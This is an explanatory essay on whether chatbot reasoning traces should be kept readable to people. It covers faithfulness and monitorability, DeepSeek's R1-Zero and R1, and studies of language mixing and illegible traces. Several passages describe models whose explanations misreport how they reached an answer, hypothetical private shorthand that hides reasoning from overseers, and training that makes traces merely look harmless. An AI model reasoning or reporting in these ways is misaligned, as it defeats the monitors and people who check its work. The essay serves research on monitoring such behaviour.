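# Human readability versus task performance in the reasoning of chatbots

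## What a reasoning model writes, and who reads it

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes which token (a word or a piece of one) should come next based on the text so far, adds that token, and repeats. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate working before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Reasoning models generally do better than ordinary language models on mathematics, programming and other tasks that take several steps. They also cost more to run because they write more.

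The trace is the model's working, which many sources call the chain of thought. The answer is the text that follows, addressed to the user. Suppose a user types "What is 36 + 59?" The trace might read: "Simple sum. 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. So 95." The answer is then "36 + 59 = 95." A current model hardly needs a trace for this sum, but the example is short enough to show what changes when the trace changes.

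### From the question to the answer

In each cycle, the model takes in the question and the trace so far and produces one more token. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where S₀ is the user's input, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Only the tokens, and what the model can recompute from them, carry over to the next cycle. The paper compares the model to a person at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word each time. That person would write down intermediate results, such as "carry 1", but would leave most of the mental work off the board and might use abbreviations that nobody else would understand.

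One cycle can do only a limited amount of computation, so a model needs the trace to solve a hard enough problem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a standard model has to pass through the trace at some point. Some newer designs loosen this limit with latent reasoning, which carries computation forward as internal numerical states instead of words.

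The model learns a convention for separating its reasoning trace from its answer. Both are ordinary text from the same network, the programmer Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning*. The model puts special markers around its reasoning, and software sends the marked text to a separate stream. This separation can fail. Ronacher reports that some older models, with their thinking switched off, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool instead, as commands whose output the computer discards.

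### How training shapes the trace

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts, here example traces and answers. If the examples use tidy English such as "write 5, carry 1", the model learns to write that way too. The trace takes its style from whoever wrote or chose the examples. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *LLM Readability as a Tool*, gives this as one reason traces are readable at all. But learning how people describe an addition does not teach the model to describe how it does its own.

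Outcome-only reward is a training signal that scores the final answer and ignores how the trace is written. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has the model attempt each question several times and gives each attempt i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward. Training then makes the tokens of attempts with positive weight more likely and those of attempts with negative weight less likely. Take four invented attempts at 36 + 59. One has a trace in plain English, one in a mixture of languages and one in a string of symbols that no person could follow, and all three end in 95. The fourth has a lucid English trace that forgets to carry and ends in 85. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The three correct attempts each get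 a weight of about +0.58 and the lucid wrong one gets −1.73. The symbols earn as much as the English.

Two things still keep the trace close to human language. The model starts with a strong tendency, learned from human text, to use words as people do, and DeepSeek's method also includes a small penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model. Neither directly rewards readability. Language drift occurs when a model's text moves away from ordinary human usage during training. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

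Training a model's answers can also affect its reasoning trace, even when developers choose not to train the trace directly. Korbak and colleagues note that the same weights usually produce both texts, so training answers to please human raters may also push the trace toward what raters like.

### The texts and their readers

A reasoning model connected to other software writes more than a trace and an answer. For the running example the texts might be these:

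| Text | Example | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1 | The model's own later steps |
| Notice before using a tool | I'll check this with a calculator. | The user |
| Tool call | {"expression": "36+59"} | A calculator program |
| Message to another agent | Please verify: 36 + 59 = 95. | Another model, or a copy of the same one |
| Answer | 36 + 59 = 95. | The user |

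The harmony format, which OpenAI designed for its openly released gpt-oss models, separates most of these kinds of text with labels. The model writes its reasoning in an "analysis" channel, text for the user in a "final" channel, and most tool calls in a "commentary" channel, labeled with the recipient's name. A tool call has to be in a data format the receiving program can parse, so the model can't write it in private shorthand.

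Users often read only the answer. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells developers not to show users the raw trace, because it may contain harmful content or disclose the developer's instructions. It recommends showing a summary written by a separate model, as in ChatGPT. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports user studies in which participants found raw traces from DeepSeek's R1 more mentally demanding and frustrating than summaries or explanations written afterwards.

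Developers read traces to find faults. If the model gets a sum wrong because it forgot to carry, a readable trace shows the mistake, and the developer can fix that step and keep the rest. Automated monitors also read traces. A monitor is a program, usually a language model, that flags suspicious behaviour so that the developer's system can block it or pass it to a person.

Another model may also read the trace to grade its steps, learn from them, or take over halfway. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the last of these by giving a weaker model part of a trace to continue. The weaker model's success counts towards the trace's legibility, as do brevity and a lack of repetition and backtracking.

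The remaining reader is the model itself, the only one that needs the trace, though it may not have it for long. OpenAI instructs developers to keep the trace only while tool calls are in progress and to drop it once the answer is complete. If the user then asks "How did you get 95?", the model has the question and its own answer but not its working, so any explanation it gives is a reconstruction.

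### Readable, conversable, faithful, monitorable

A text is readable, or "legible" in many sources, if a competent person can follow it in a language they know. Readability therefore depends on who that person is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) takes the person to be the user, and its scale from 0 to 4 gives full marks only to a trace in the language of the question. The scale does not measure whether the reasoning is right, so a trace that tries several wrong approaches can still score 4. A second scale measures coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning that someone with the user's expertise would need to arrive at the same output. For a sum harder than 36 + 59, a trace containing only "the total is obvious" would be fully readable but have no coverage.

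A model is conversable if a person can question it, understand it and correct it in ordinary language. Judging this takes several turns of conversation, not a single text. For example, suppose a user asks for 36 + 59 and the model answers 95. If the user then writes "sorry, I meant 69", the model should reply 105. If the user instead asks why the tens digit is 9 and not 8, the model should mention the carried ten.

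A trace is faithful if it reports the considerations that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for faithfulness. First, the steps must be causally relevant. If "carry 1" is changed to "carry 0" and the model continues from there, the answer should change from 95 to 85; if it stays at 95, the step had no effect on it. Second, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning and not on something else, such as a note in the prompt that gives the total. Third, the trace must disclose every critical cause of the answer. Fourth, the steps should be sound, meaning correct by the standards of the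 subject.

Barez and colleagues say the last condition is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but they also count it among conditions that are jointly necessary. The definition used above does not require it. If a model forgets to carry a digit and its trace shows that mistake, the trace is a faithful account of what the model did.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the computation a faithful trace must carry. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the question to influence the answer through the trace, and counts any direct shortcut from question to answer as unfaithful. This standard is demanding for easy problems, because a model that can produce 95 at once from the question will probably fail it, however faithful its trace looks. Barez and colleagues require only that the trace identify the important causes and relate them correctly, and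 it may leave out the rest.

A reader can understand every step of a model's reasoning and still not know which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by restarting the model many times just before and just after it and comparing how often the model reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wondered in two nearly identical sentences whether it had made an error. The first sentence did not change the probability of reaching that answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to about 94 per cent. Capable language models given only the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but not nearly as well as the noise in the measurements would have allowed.

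A trace is monitorable if an observer can use it to predict or detect the behaviour that matters. Both the observer and the behaviour have to be specified, since a trace may reveal an intention to deceive and still be useless for predicting arithmetic slips. According to Korbak and colleagues, a trace that omits much of the computation can still be worth monitoring if the incriminating part tends to appear in it. A model can also be monitorable without doing all its work in words. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a Google DeepMind model that refines a whole block of text at once and passes numerical vectors between rounds, and found it about as monitorable as the conventional model on which it is based. They add that the result depends on particular design choices and may not hold for later models with latent reasoning.

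### Four cases

The first invented case is a readable but unfaithful trace, one that misreports how the model reached its answer. A user asks for 36 + 59, and the model writes out the school method, including the carrying, but arrives at 95 in some other way. A monitor can still check whether the sum is right, but it can't rely on the trace to predict which sums the model will get wrong, because the trace describes a method the model didn't use.

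Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a real case close to this one. When the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same addition, one path estimates the total while another works out the last digit, and the two combine. Asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1. It gave this description in reply to a question, not in a trace before the answer, though Barez and colleagues treat the two alike. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

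In the second case the trace is correct but in Italian, which the user does not know: "Sei più nove fa quindici, scrivo cinque e riporto uno." On the scales of Emmons and colleagues, it would get 0 for legibility and could still get 4 for coverage. It may be entirely faithful, and a monitor that handles Italian will be able to process it. This is a real problem for the user, but it is easy to fix because a translator who has never seen the model can translate the trace.

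The third case has no such translator, only a model that uses a private shorthand and can translate it on request. Levy and colleagues give an example with another calculation, in which the model writes every intermediate number ten too high and subtracts the ten whenever it uses one. For 36 + 59, the trace reads "25, 90, 105" and the answer is 95. This looks like botched arithmetic to an outsider, but subtracting ten from each number gives 15 from the units, 80 from the tens, and the total of 95. The trace is unreadable but may still be faithful, since the model does calculate with those numbers. Whether it is monitorable depends on who has the key. If the only key is the model's own translation, that translation is a new text, which can be fluent and false like the trace in the first case. An overseer would want to test it, for instance by decoding other traces with the same rule and checking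 that the results fit the answers. Because developers usually discard the old trace, the model also has to receive it again before translating it.

In the fourth case, the trace is unreadable and has no translation, but the model gives a clear answer and can defend it in conversation. The user asks why 36 + 59 is 95, and the model replies that 36 + 60 is 96 and 59 is one less than 60. The user objects that 3 + 5 is 8, and the model explains where the extra ten comes from. This defence is a good reason to believe the answer, and the user can check it with a pencil, but it is not evidence of what happened in the trace. That hardly matters for a sum, but it matters a good deal if the user has asked which of two treatments to choose and cannot check the reply, because a defence can be persuasive without revealing the consideration that decided the matter.

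### What the question asks

"Optimise for human readability" can mean three things. The first is training the answer to be readable, which hardly anyone objects to in a model that talks to people. The second is training the trace, with readable examples or a reward for readable working. The third is only avoiding training that pushes the trace away from human language. A developer who takes this approach gives no reward for style, but avoids heavy penalties on length, designs that move the reasoning into latent states, and perhaps very long runs of outcome-only reward. The second and third can call for opposite decisions. Korbak and colleagues worry that direct training on the trace may make it a less faithful record, and that large-scale outcome-only reward may make it drift, so both carry risks for a developer who wants to monitor traces.

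"Machine-to-machine use" is also ambiguous. A model can write text for its own later steps in any code it can use, such as the numbers written ten too high, but text for a different model has to be in a code both models share. Human language is the only code that nearly all models already share. Text for copies of the same model falls somewhere in between.

The dispute is then over whether the developer of a model that talks to people, whose answers will be readable in any case, should give up some accuracy or use more computing to keep the trace readable too. DeepSeek's measurements of this tradeoff apply to training the trace for readability. Evidence of language drift helps show whether the trace stays readable when the developer chooses not to train it. Efficiency arguments for compressed or latent reasoning concern the model's own later steps, and they extend to messages between different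 models only if the recipient can use the same code. Users need to ask, check and correct, which depends first on the answer and on conversability, and also on the trace where they cannot check the answer on its own merits. Overseers need the trace itself to be readable, so their needs directly affect the choice between training it and leaving it alone. Proposals to separate reasoning from explanation combine a readable answer with an unconstrained trace, and they depend on whether a model's defence of its answer can be trusted on matters harder to check than 36 + 59.

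## DeepSeek's two models and the price of readable reasoning

In January 2025, DeepSeek released two reasoning models built on the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It let R1-Zero's reasoning trace take whatever form led to correct answers. For R1, it used extra data and training stages to make the trace easier to read, and it reported that one of those steps slightly reduced performance. It published the weights of both models, so outsiders could compare them.

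### R1-Zero: no examples to imitate

R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, without first seeing any example traces. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two kinds of reward. The main one was for accuracy, which a program checked by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running the model's code against tests. The other was for putting the reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek asked for nothing more because it wanted to see how the reasoning would develop by itself.

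On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7 per cent. A later version of the paper gives the average as 77.9 per cent. The reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to go back over its steps. Partway through an algebra problem, one intermediate version wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

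The English is odd but easy to follow. DeepSeek complained that many other outputs were hard to read and that some mixed languages. The answers were part of the problem, because R1-Zero tended to follow a long trace with only the result and no explanation. Training penalized the model for straying from an earlier version of itself, but DeepSeek periodically replaced that version with the current one, so the model could still move far from its starting point in small steps.

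### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek began training R1 by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand readable examples, made largely from R1-Zero's traces. It had R1-Zero attempt a varied set of problems several times each and kept the attempts that were correct and readable, with no repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, then rewrote more of them in the same style and translated any passages in other languages into the language of the question, and people checked the results. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns.

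The edited traces no longer record how R1-Zero reached its answers. R1's traces can still be faithful, because R1 had to solve problems while writing in the new style, but their musing, first-person tone is weak evidence about what goes on inside the model. DeepSeek itself attributes this tone mainly to its own engineering.

DeepSeek next applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science and logic, with an added reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate several traces for each question, kept only those with correct answers, and threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. It then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set.

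The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, this time also for human preferences. Programs still checked the mathematics and code, while separate models scored general responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but the harmlessness score also covered the trace. Training therefore directly rewarded R1 for traces that looked harmless, which carries the risk to faithfulness that Korbak and colleagues describe.

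### The reward for keeping to one language

The language-consistency reward is a simple fraction:

R_language = (words of the trace in the target language) / (all words of the trace).

DeepSeek added the language-consistency reward directly to the accuracy reward. Suppose an English-speaking user asks for 36 + 59 and the trace is "Six plus nine fa quindici, write five, carry one. Three plus five plus one fa nove." Twelve of the sixteen words are English, so the language-consistency reward is 12/16 = 0.75. The correct answer adds 1, for a total of 1.75, leaving aside the format reward. The same trace entirely in English would earn 2.

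The effect on training depends on the other attempts in the group. Take four invented attempts at the sum:

| Attempt | Accuracy | Language | Total | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.26 |
| Mixed as above, correct | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | +0.70 |
| Italian throughout, correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.98 |
| English throughout, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.98 |

The weights come from the formula in the previous section. Training discourages the correct Italian trace exactly as much as the wrong English one. A little mixing lowers the score much less, and a correct attempt can never score below a wrong one. This may help explain why a model could learn to stay in one language without losing much accuracy. The reward mostly separates correct attempts from each other, and only a complete change of language cancels the benefit of being right.

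The fraction measures only which language the words belong to. "Carry the nine the write plus" scores a perfect 1. So does a trace that gives ordinary English words private meanings, repeats the same sentence forty times, or describes in good English a method the model did not use. The reward can also penalise sensible behaviour. If the user asks for help with an Italian poem, a trace that quotes the poem scores lower than one that does not. Of the four cases in the previous section, the reward addresses only the second, the trace in a language the user doesn't know.

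### What the reward cost

DeepSeek tested how this reward affects performance with an ablation, a comparison of two training runs that differ only in whether they include the reward. The test used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model that had learned to reason by imitating R1's outputs. DeepSeek reports a "slight" loss in coding performance with the reward, but shows the results as curves on a graph and does not state the size of the loss in the text. The company kept the reward on the grounds that people prefer readable traces.

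The design is right, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. The model tested has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while R1 has 671 billion. A larger model might lose less performance from keeping to one language, because it handles each language better, or it might lose more, because it benefits more from mixing them. The ablation also covers only the language of the words. It doesn't measure the effect of the conversational style, the short paragraphs or the rewritten examples, so it can't show how much readability as a whole reduced R1's performance.

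It is tempting to get that estimate by setting R1 beside R1-Zero. These are the scores in the first version of the paper:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 71.0% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (rating in programming contests) | 1444 | 2029 |

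Taken at face value, the results show that readability made the model better at nearly everything, with a 16-point gain in programming. The later version of the paper narrows the AIME gap to about 2 points and also puts R1-Zero ahead on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad. That evidence suggests that readability somewhat lowered performance on science and olympiad problems.

Neither reading is sound, because R1 was also trained on some 800,000 further examples and given a second round of reinforcement learning, either of which could have raised or lowered its scores. For example, R1 scored 63.7 per cent on a test of factual questions in Chinese, less than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, mainly because safety training had taught it to refuse some of the questions. DeepSeek says R1 would have scored over 70 per cent without that training. Someone who looked only at the scores might have wrongly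 blamed the readable traces for the lower score.

The comparison shows that a model can reason readably and still beat its unconstrained counterpart on most of these tests, so any performance lost to readability was small enough for other training to make up for. The same extra data and training stages might have produced an even better model without the demands on style and language.

### DeepSeek's reasons, and a contrary view

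DeepSeek wanted readable traces mostly for the sake of its product, and it calls its motive for the first set of examples "primarily product-driven." It says users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning sounds like a person thinking in the first person, and that mixed languages make it harder to follow and less satisfying. DeepSeek also wanted to share readable reasoning with other developers. It expected better performance too, since it found that examples designed with human habits of reasoning in mind gave better results than R1-Zero's.

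The paper acknowledges that the human-sounding style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential that human ways of reasoning would limit. These admissions matter because DeepSeek's case rests on what users like, and a trace can be engaging without helping anyone find a mistake. A later section covers tests of how people rate R1's traces and whether they benefit from them.

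Mike Knoop thought that R1-Zero, the less polished of DeepSeek's two models, was the important one. He co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that require a system to adapt to unfamiliar problems. In ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), published nine days after the models' release, he argued that human examples are a bottleneck because they take people time to produce, and a model that depends on them improves most in the subjects where they are available. R1-Zero had learned to reason without any. If that method continued to work at a larger scale, developers could improve models by spending more on computing, without more human experts.

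His evidence was that the two models scored almost equally well on ARC-AGI-1, with 14 per cent for R1-Zero and 15.8 per cent for R1. R1-Zero used an average of 11,000 tokens per task, at a cost of $0.11, and R1 about 6,000, at $0.06. Knoop stressed the similar scores, but the token counts are also relevant to readability. If readable reasoning were wordier, R1 would probably have used more tokens than R1-Zero, but it used about half as many. This comparison has the same weakness as DeepSeek's own, since the models differ in much else, but it gives no sign that a readable trace has to be long.

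Knoop also found "little to no evidence of incoherence" in R1-Zero's output on these puzzles, which resemble the mathematics and programming on which DeepSeek had trained it. He concluded that human examples are unnecessary for accurate and legible reasoning where a program can check the answers. His tests support this, though he gives no measure of coherence. He also conjectured that R1-Zero's kind of training could lead a model to create its own internal language for a subject. If rewarding only outcomes leaves reasoning legible, keeping it readable means giving up little performance, but if such training produces a private language, it may mean giving up a good deal.

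The bottleneck is also less serious than it sounds. R1's first examples took only modest human work, because R1-Zero supplied the raw material and DeepSeek-V3 did much of the rewriting. Knoop himself concluded that human examples are necessary for reasoning to extend beyond subjects with checkable answers. Much of what users ask a chatbot has no checkable answer, such as a request to comment on a letter or help them decide between two jobs. His argument is strongest for systems that prove theorems or write code, and much weaker for chatbots.

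### Preventing a model from changing language

If mixing languages helps a model to reason, preventing it should lower the model's scores. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They first counted how often ten models switched between Chinese and English on the MATH-500 problems, ignoring formulas. QwQ-32B-Preview switched at least once in 77.4 per cent of the problems when they were given in Chinese, but in only 0.6 per cent when they were given in English. Models that had fine-tuning and preference training, but no reinforcement learning on checkable answers, switched least.

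The researchers also followed a smaller model through successive stages of reinforcement learning. The model mixed languages more as training went on, although nobody had asked for this. Among attempts at the same problem, those that mixed languages did better on average than those in a single language, so training made mixing more likely.

Some of the switches have an obvious use. In a Chinese passage about dividing by zero, the model wrote the English word "undefined", which is one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. It also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division". At other times it got stuck and changed language altogether, which seldom led to a correct solution. Most switches involved only a word or short phrase and would not trouble a reader who knows both languages.

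For the main experiment, the researchers blocked English by restricting the model to Chinese tokens throughout its response. Its accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017). On fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, the same restriction raised accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the model is better at these questions in Chinese, probably because it saw many like them in that language during training, but still tends to switch to English. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or harm, and used it to decide when the model should change language. This raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

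Mixing languages therefore sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. The 5.6-point loss measures what happens when someone takes English away from a model that has learned to rely on it. A model trained from the start to reason in Chinese might find other ways to express the same steps, so training for one language could reduce performance by much less than 5.6 points. DeepSeek's "slight" loss suggests this, although the models and tests are different.

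On the Chinese problems, R1 switched languages in 27.1 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in only 10.9 per cent, which seems to contradict DeepSeek, since it had trained R1 to avoid switching. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause may be their use of greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. DeepSeek advises against greedy decoding for models with long outputs because it leads to repetition and unstable results. The result also depends partly on the measure, because R1 switched on more problems but wrote only 0.38 per cent of its tokens in the other language, against 0.82 per cent for R1-Zero. DeepSeek's reward is based on that share, and by that standard R1 was more consistent.

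### Asking for the user's own language

These models are most proficient in Chinese and English. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) covered a wider group of users by giving six open models 370 mathematics and science questions, each in eleven languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. Four of the models were smaller ones trained on R1's outputs, and two came from the Skywork-OR1 series.

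At first the researchers simply told the models which language to think in, but the models often did not follow this instruction on hard questions. On AIME problems, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 followed it less than half the time. When told to think in French, it almost always thought in English, and the full-sized R1 had the same problem. When told to think in Japanese about a question in Japanese, it wrote mainly in Chinese.

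They then tried a stronger method. They began the trace themselves, with a sentence in the user's language announcing that the model would think in that language, and let the model continue. This one sentence was usually enough to keep the trace in the right language. These are the results for the two largest models, averaged over all eleven languages:

| Model and test | Traces in the requested language: told → begun for it | Correct answers: told → begun for it |
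|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 32B, AIME | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| R1-distilled 32B, GPQA | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| R1-distilled 32B, school mathematics | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, GPQA | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, school mathematics | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

On the hard tests, both models lost between a sixth and a third of their correct answers. On school mathematics, one lost a little and the other gained slightly. The loss from reasoning in the user's language thus depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. Qi and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the loss shrinks as models get larger. In the R1-distilled series, the smallest model lost 44 per cent of its correct AIME answers and the largest 33 per cent. On GPQA, however,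 the larger Skywork model lost 26 per cent and the smaller one only 12.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 translated examples in each of three languages. Afterwards it used Thai and Telugu nearly every time they asked for them, and Japanese about 80 per cent of the time, but it gave fewer correct answers. With 250 examples, accuracy recovered only slightly. So few examples may teach a model which language to write in without teaching it to reason well in that language. The experiment doesn't show whether a much larger set, such as a hundred thousand examples, would do both.

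*Think Natively* (2025) went further and used reinforcement learning, with one reward for language consistency and another that draws on the model's own English responses. When the researchers trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model without the consistency reward, its accuracy rose and it answered every question in English, the language in which it already reasoned best. The trade-off therefore remained even in a model trained specifically to overcome it.

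### Readers of neither English nor Chinese

These studies found a much larger loss in performance from readable reasoning than DeepSeek's ablation did, largely because they measure something else. An English trace is already readable to anyone who knows English, and accuracy falls in these studies because the reasoning is moved into a language in which the model has had little practice. DeepSeek's questions for reinforcement learning were all in Chinese or English, and the company acknowledges that R1 may mix languages when users write in others. The averages in the table include English and Chinese, so the loss for speakers of the other nine languages is probably larger than it shows.

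A user who reads only Thai can have a separate program translate an English trace, as with the Italian example earlier. Qi and colleagues found that reasoning in English gave more correct answers even when the question was in another language, so the user would keep the better answer and could still read the reasoning. If one translation looks doubtful, the user can compare it with another. Translation takes extra computing, and the translator will make mistakes, probably more often in the languages with the least training data. Correcting the model is also harder, because the user objects to the Thai translation and the model has to find the matching step in the English.

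Their experiments also have limits that matter for this user. The questions were all machine-translated mathematics and science problems with short answers, so part of the loss may come from poor translations. On a question about Thai tenancy law, English might well be the worse language to reason in, as it was for the Chinese entrance examination. The researchers did not ask users whether they wanted traces in their own language or made better decisions with them. They assumed that users would, and they call for tests with real users.

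## Why rewarding only the answer lets the trace drift from human language

R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which suggests that training a model for performance makes its reasoning hard to read. Whether and how the hard-to-read text helps the model largely determines how difficult it is to prevent and how much performance would be lost by preventing it.

### How the trace drops out of the reward

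Under outcome-only reward, training raises the probability that the model ends with the correct answer y to a question x. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write this probability as a sum over every trace z that the model might produce:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Here π(z | x) is the probability that the model writes trace z, and π(y | x, z) is the probability that it then answers y. As in the earlier made-up attempts at 36 + 59, private symbols earn the same reward as the school method if they lead to 95 just as often.

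The reward therefore allows the trace to change without causing it to. The change could happen by chance. DeepSeek's method strengthens or weakens a whole attempt at once, so if a few successful attempts happen to contain an odd phrase, the phrase becomes more likely along with the arithmetic. The symbols might also lead to 95 more often than the school method does, in which case training would steadily make them more likely. Undoing a chance change should reduce accuracy only slightly, while undoing an advantageous one would reduce it more.

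### By-product, habit or shorthand

Strange text may be a by-product of unstable training that damaged the model's ability to write coherently. On this view, the odd words contribute nothing to the answer.

The strange language may instead be a habit that training happened to reinforce. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) compares this to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. If a model reasons well but also produces an odd word, rewarding the correct answer makes both more likely. In a comment on the essay, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, cited Meta's report on its coding model CWM. Meta found that gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but could increase later when some attempts containing it succeeded.

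A verbal habit can become useful even if the words carry no meaning. Each extra word gives the model another cycle of computation, and a familiar word may serve as a cue for the next step. 1a3orn suggests that filler might also help a model stop repeating itself by pushing the repetitive reasoning further back in the text. In one trace, OpenAI's o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then returned to the question.

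The remaining possibility is a shorthand that helps the model reason, with words that express more meaning in less space or make distinctions that English lacks. It could begin with one familiar word used in a slightly unusual sense and spread from there.

These explanations predict different results in two kinds of test:

| Explanation | Accuracy if the strange words are removed | Strange traces compared with readable ones on the same question |
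|---|---|---|
| By-product | Unchanged | No better |
| Habit | Unchanged or lower, depending on how far the model relies on them | No better |
| Shorthand | Much lower | Better |

Removing the unusual words from a trace can rule out the possibility that they are just a by-product, but it can't show whether they are a habit the model relies on or a shorthand that works better than ordinary English. Only a comparison with readable traces can show that. The comparison also bears most directly on how much performance is lost by making traces readable, because a developer could replace a habit with ordinary English and lose little, but replacing a better shorthand would make the model worse.

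### Fourteen models on science questions

Arun Jose ran both tests in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), which Sullivan and Koller cite as evidence of drift in leading models. He tested fourteen models on questions from GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test that DeepSeek also used, and removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. The ten reasoning models were R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3-235B, and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's outputs.

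GPT-4o graded how hard each trace was to follow. A score of 1 meant ordinary prose, 3 meant some clipped sentences, and anything above 5 meant text that was difficult to monitor. Every reasoning model tested except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, then returned to clear language for the answer. DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model as R1, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose attributed the problem to reinforcement learning. Model size made little difference.

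Jose also divided R1's traces into passages of about 5,000 characters and graded the legibility of each. The beginning was usually clear, and the later parts were much more likely to be illegible. One trace on a chemistry question began with a plain restatement of the problem, which scored 1. A later passage, which scored 7, mixed phrases such as "sending guilty ethan" with the names of molecules. Harder questions also produced less legible traces, even after he adjusted for their greater length.

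In the removal test, he cut QwQ's traces where they became illegible, ended the reasoning there, and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which would take a model from 40 correct answers in a hundred to about 19. This is evidence against the idea that the illegible text is purely a by-product, but it is weaker than it first appears, because the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later. Part of the loss may also come from making the model stop early.

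He then had QwQ attempt every question 100 times and checked whether its illegible attempts succeeded more or less often than its readable ones. They did better on some questions and worse on others, and the average correlation was close to zero (r = 0.061). If the strange text were a superior shorthand, the illegible attempts should have had a clear advantage. Jose concluded that the text was most likely a habit, useful to the model but no more effective than ordinary language, so training for readable traces need not reduce performance much.

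This comparison is limited because illegible text wasn't randomly assigned to attempts. If QwQ tends to become illegible when an attempt is already going badly, the comparison could miss some benefit of the illegible text.

### The same model from another host

Jose did not run R1 on his own computers. He sent the questions to hosting companies, which download a model's published weights and charge for its use. Another researcher later repeated the R1 experiment with Jose's code, on 100 questions with three attempts each, but through a different host:

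| | Original host | Other host |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
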